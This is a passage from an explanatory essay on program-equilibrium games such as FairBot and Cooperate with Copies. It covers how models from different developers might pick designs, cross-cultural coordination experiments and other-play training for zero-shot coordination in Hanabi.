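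| ε-grounded FairBot | Cooperates | Defects with probability 1 − ε | Cooperates | Cooperates |

CIMCIC behaves like proof-based FairBot in all four tests, so telling them apart would require reading the code. Programs that search for proofs may also be too slow to run. The Lean proofs by Duclaux and colleagues can avoid this problem by establishing the outcome of a match without a full search.

For each pair of developers, the results should show separately how often their models choose the same design and how often their programs cooperate. These figures can differ widely. Two models that always write Cooperate with Copies, but never in the same words, would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. If one model always wrote ε-grounded FairBot and the other always wrote a working proof-based FairBot, they would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

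Five developers with 100 programs each would give 100,000 pairings between programs from different developers, but precision depends on the number of programs, not the number of pairings. If a model writes some design half the time, an estimate from 100 programs will usually fall between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to detect a strong default but not a slight preference.

Asking language models for 1,000 short programs would cost little. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner spent less than $50 on all their experiments, though newer reasoning models can cost more per answer.

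## Developers with different cultures and training data

If models from five companies each wrote a program for the same request, the programs could differ for reasons unrelated to each model's ability to analyze the game. The companies train their models on different text, give them different instructions and employ people who have read different papers. Some of these differences would change only a program's wording, while others would change its design.

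### Where developers differ

The main papers on program games are in English, so a model trained mostly on text in another language may have seen less about these games, although the code in those papers is the same for every reader. Companies may also train on private code, which would probably affect how a model names variables and lays out lines more than whether it searches for proofs or runs simulations. Differences in naming and layout matter only for Cooperate with Copies.

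Each company also does its own later training, which can replace a habit that came from the corpus.

Developers often place standing instructions ahead of every user's request, and these can rule out a design altogether. The sensible security rule "Never run code from an unknown source" forbids ε-grounded FairBot. "Keep programs short" makes a theorem prover unlikely and favours Cooperate with Copies. Small changes in an instruction can also matter. When Aharon and colleagues asked models for the option most salient to humans, coordination barely improved, but their prompt about culture helped a lot.

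### What each research tradition may find obvious

Designers who learned about program games from economics papers and those who learned about them on LessWrong may find different programs obvious. The table is an inference from what each literature emphasises, not a survey result. A smart contract is a program that automatically carries out a deal on a blockchain, a shared public record.

| Tradition | What a designer may find obvious | What it cooperates with |
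|---|---|---|
| Economists' conditional commitments | Play the agreed move if the texts match, and punish otherwise | The same text only |
| Provability work discussed on LessWrong | Proof-based FairBot | Any of the four tolerant designs |
| Repeated games | Run the other program and copy its move, as in ε-grounded FairBot | The tolerant designs, if PrudentBot's θ is low enough |
| Smart contracts | Check that the other program's code has an approved fingerprint | Approved code only |

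A designer from the provability tradition and one from repeated games could each submit their favourite program without knowing about the other's, and the two programs would cooperate. An economist and a smart-contract developer might both favour programs that check whether the other program is identical to their own, but these would defect against each other unless both designers had chosen the same text. Smart-contract developers may find it easier to choose the same text as each other, since they often reuse published code.

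Habits from repeated games can also mislead designers. Tit for Tat cooperates on its first move, so in a one-round game it is equivalent to CooperateBot, which PrudentBot exploits.

### Players in India and the United States

Abitbol (2009) argues in *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* that shared culture could help with each of the ways people find focal points. People who choose on impulse are more likely to match if the same things catch their attention. Those who guess at other people's impulses need accurate beliefs about those impulses, and those who look for a rule need concepts that the other person also uses.

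People from different cultures can even notice different things. Abitbol cites a 2001 experiment by Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett, in which Japanese and American participants watched the same animated underwater scenes. When asked what they had seen, the Japanese participants said more about the background and how things related to each other than the Americans did.

Abitbol repeated Schelling's questions with 199 people from 45 countries but had to change the most famous one, about where to meet in New York. It made little sense for an international group, so participants instead chose a capital city in which to meet during an imaginary trip around the world.

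Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, tested how people from different countries coordinate when fairness is at stake. Over 1,000 people took part online, mostly from India and the United States. According to *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a press release about the study, each pair had to choose the same one of three outcomes:

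| Outcome | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Unequal, favouring player 2 | 20 cents | 50 cents |
| Unequal, favouring player 1 | 50 cents | 20 cents |

If their choices differed, both got nothing. Most players chose the equal outcome, but players in India were more likely than the Americans to choose an unequal one, sometimes even the one that gave them only 20 cents. Jackson explained that settling for 20 makes sense if you think the other player may insist on an unequal split. If your partner is sure to choose either the equal outcome, which gives you 30 cents, or the one that gives them 50, settling for 20 pays more on average when the chance that they choose the 50 is above 60%. At exactly 60%, both choices pay you an average of 12 cents (20 × 0.6 = 30 × 0.4).

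Indian players could usually predict that other Indians would choose an unequal outcome, but they wrongly expected Americans to do the same. Americans also wrongly expected Indians to play like Americans. *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* reports that players matched significantly more often, and earned significantly more, when their partner came from their own population.

This kind of projection could also mislead program designers. Someone who has worked on provability for years may assume that every competent designer thinks of FairBot first. However, Jackson and Xing's players disagreed about whether to aim for equal payoffs, and a Prisoner's Dilemma with one obvious cooperative outcome gives designers less to disagree about. Jackson and Xing's result applies more directly to the two-division game, in which two groups could disagree about who should get the larger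 share.

### Knowing that others see it differently

*Heterogeneous focal points, fairness, and coordination* presents a model in which the fairest outcome is the obvious choice for some players but not for others, and players can be aware of this. That awareness can be enough for them to coordinate, because players who have no obvious choice can follow those who do.

Jackson and Xing's payoffs can illustrate the idea, although this calculation is simpler than the paper's model. Suppose a share s of players always choose the equal outcome because it seems obvious to them. The rest choose each of the three outcomes a third of the time. If you see no obvious choice yourself, your expected earnings in cents are:

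- Choose the equal outcome: 30 × (s + (1 − s)/3)
- Choose the outcome that gives you 50: 50 × (1 − s)/3

The equal outcome is better if s is above 2/11 (about 18%). So a fairly small group with a fixed idea of what is obvious can guide everyone who knows about it.

In the model, coordination also depends on what players get when they fail to match. In this example, if a mismatch paid each player 10 cents instead of nothing, gambling on 50 would be less costly, and s would have to be above 25%.

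### Mixed pairs that do better

In *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures*, Camera, Gilmore and colleagues (2024) conclude that cross-cultural pairing can make outcomes more efficient. They studied American and Chinese participants who could choose an efficient but risky action. Americans, especially women, chose it more often when their counterpart was Chinese, while Chinese men chose it less often when their counterpart was American.

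These participants changed their behaviour depending on whom they faced, so they weren't simply projecting their own habits. But the Chinese men and the Americans adjusted in opposite directions, and a designer who knew only that the other side was foreign could not have predicted which way it would adjust.

People from the same country can also differ. Brooks, Hoff and Pandey (2018), in *Cultural impediments to learning to cooperate*, studied high- and low-caste men in rural India. According to Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor*, 122 men from 10 villages took part. Players kept the same partner and repeatedly chose between trying to cooperate and staying independent. In Brooks and colleagues' payoffs, both players earn 4 if both try to cooperate, a player who tries alone loses 3, and a player who stays independent earns 1 whatever the other does.

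Trying to cooperate is worthwhile only if you think there is more than a 4/7 chance (about 57%) that your partner will too. Earlier experiments with American students had suggested that fixed pairs almost always learn to cooperate. Results from India contradicted this, and the researchers think that cultures differ in whether people take a loss caused by a partner's move as an insult. Knowing that a player is from India is therefore only a rough guide to what they expect, and a developer's nationality is probably just as rough a guide.

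### The language of the request

A model trained by one company on one corpus could respond differently to the same request in Hindi and in English. The change of language might lead it to draw on different examples, or it might have learned about program games mainly from English text and fail to apply that knowledge to a question in Hindi. Conversely, models from two countries might write the same program because their developers collected the same public code.

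Davey and colleagues compared everyday answers in 13 languages, but their comparison doesn't settle this because it doesn't show whether a model still favours the same program when the language changes.

An experiment could separate the influence of language from that of the developer's country by giving each model the same request in several languages. If one model's programs changed with the language, the developer's country could not be the reason. If models from different countries disagreed in the same language, the cause could be their corpora, their later training or their standing instructions, and knowing the countries wouldn't be enough to identify which.

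### When different favourites still cooperate

Suppose two groups of developers choose among the same three programs, but with different probabilities:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Group B** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the programs are three texts of Cooperate with Copies, two developers cooperate only if they choose the same one:

- Within either group: 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54
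- Across the groups: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.29

If a match earns 3 points and a mismatch earns 1, a developer expects 2.08 points against a developer from the same group and 1.58 against one from the other group.

A group A developer who knew these figures could submit program 2 when facing group B, and would then match 70% of the time. But if the group B developer also switched to the other group's favourite, program 1, they would never match. Knowing the other group's favourite helps only if the developers also know which of them should switch.

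Now suppose program 1 is proof-based FairBot, program 2 is ε-grounded FairBot and program 3 is one fixed text of Cooperate with Copies. The two FairBots cooperate with each other, so two developers from different groups cooperate whenever both choose a FairBot or both choose the fixed text. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The cooperation rate is also 82% within each group, so the groups' different favourites no longer matter. Persuading group B to share group A's preference for FairBot would not increase cooperation. The remaining 18% of pairs fail to cooperate because one developer submits Cooperate with Copies and the other doesn't. If both groups chose Cooperate with Copies 5% of the time instead of 10%, cooperation would rise to 90.5%. Developers from different traditions would therefore gain more by abandoning exact matching than by agreeing on one famous tolerant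 design.

### Training agents to avoid arbitrary conventions

Researchers who train AI agents face a similar problem. In self-play, an agent learns a cooperative game by playing with copies of itself or with a fixed training partner. The pair can develop conventions that a new partner couldn't guess. For example, two robots might learn to avoid each other by swerving to their right, while a separately trained pair learns to swerve left. If one robot from each pair met, they would crash.

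Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a training method that discourages such conventions. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

In a game where two agents score only if they pull the same lever, nine levers are worth 1 point to each agent and one is worth 0.9. A self-play agent learns to pull one of the 1-point levers, because that scores highest with its training partner. But a separately trained agent has probably settled on a different one. The two match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points each. If both pull the unique 0.9-point lever, each gets 0.9.

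Other-play leads agents to the 0.9-point lever in these steps:

1. List the ways of relabelling the game that leave it essentially unchanged. Here, this means swapping the 1-point levers with each other.
2. In each training game, choose a random relabelling for each agent separately.
3. Reward the agents for the points they earn together despite the different labels.

Ordinary self-play looks for a pair of strategies that maximises the expected score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ. With other-play, an agent that learns "pull lever 3" matches its partner only one time in nine during training, because the partner's lever 3 could be any of the nine. Pulling the 0.9-point lever always works, because it remains the only lever with that payoff after any relabelling.

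Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can't see their own cards and have to rely on hints from their partner. Swapping the card colours leaves the game unchanged, so the researchers relabelled the colours during training. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four types of neural network. Self-play here means a leading training method of the time, and the extra task was to predict whether a card was playable:

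| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved agents' scores with separately trained partners and barely lowered their scores with training partners. Without other-play, one self-play agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood it as "play your second card". The extra task helped even more than other-play did, so relabelling isn't the only way to discourage private conventions.

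Twenty people from a board game club played with two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained by other-play and 9.15 with one trained by self-play. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. An agent can therefore coordinate well with agents very similar to it and still be a poor partner for others, and models from the same family carry the same risk.

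### Applying the idea to program designers

Designers could follow the same principle and choose a program that would work even if the other designer had never heard of their conventions. In program games, other-play would treat the many texts of Cooperate with Copies like the nine 1-point levers, because they are equally good when they match and nothing in the game distinguishes them. FairBot is closer to the 0.9-point lever, because its copies cooperate with each other even if their variables have different names, but the designer doesn't have to give up any points to get a match.

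The work of Hu and colleagues supports choosing a tolerant design in the Prisoner's Dilemma only by analogy, because they study games in which all players share the same reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can gain at each other's expense.

Other-play can also fail when several strategies tie for the best score. Hu and colleagues argued that if both players use other-play, neither can do better by switching to another method. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that this argument assumes a single best strategy. If the tied strategies don't work with each other, two separately trained agents can still choose different ones. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may explain the roughly 8-point gap between the Hanabi agents' scores with training partners and with strangers.

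In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ties between tolerant designs do little harm because the designs are compatible. In the two-division game, swapping the players' seats turns division A into division B, so ignoring labels removes any basis for choosing between them.

Treutlein and colleagues proved that adding a shared rule for breaking ties solves the problem in their setting. They find this unsatisfactory, though, because an arbitrary rule agreed in advance is the sort of convention the approach was meant to avoid. They instead propose letting designers share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. Two people who have read about FairBot and then write their own versions are in much the same position.

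Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that sharing only the idea can work. They wrote 22 versions of an other-play training program for Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers use as an alternative to Hanabi. The versions differed in details such as the type of neural network and how its starting weights were set. The researchers trained each version eight times and discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own training partners.

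For the other 11, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. Independent developers could apply the same filter, since each can test a program against its own copy before submitting it.

However, one team wrote all these versions, and every version used other-play. The result suggests that differences in code matter little once developers agree on a method, but it doesn't help them agree on one. Developers who have never heard of other-play won't use it, so its success also depends on a precedent.

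Ignoring labels can also be wasteful when people do share them. Suppose a share p of designers submit a famous text of Cooperate with Copies and everyone else submits FairBot. Your expected payoffs are:

- Submit the famous text: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- Submit FairBot: 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

The famous text is the better choice once more than half of designers use it. A designer who then ignored its fame on principle would lose points by avoiding the convention most others followed.

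### A text that anyone can look up

Hu and colleagues leave out shared labels because they assume the agents have no common background. They say that focal points such as the meeting place in New York depend on context that people already share. But designers can create some of that context by publishing it. If the telephone directory in Oberlin had printed "the caller rings back", the newcomer would not have needed to work out the custom from four interrupted calls.

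An economist in Delhi and a logician in California can both use a public text if they can find it and run the code, even if they have different intuitions about fairness or notice different things. Binmore and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since ten practice games were enough to override whatever bargaining norms their participants had brought with them. But reading a text is a weaker experience than playing ten games, and their participants could also see what everyone else was doing.

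If the text is dated, designers can tell which version to copy when a design has changed, as PrudentBot did when Oesterheld relaxed its second test. They can also better judge whether a model could have learned the text. If it appeared before both companies collected their training data, both models may have been trained on it. If it appeared later, a developer can still paste it into the request.

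Publishing a text isn't enough to make it the common standard. If each tradition publishes its own, designers could split among them, and in the two-division game the side that gets less under one text might prefer another.
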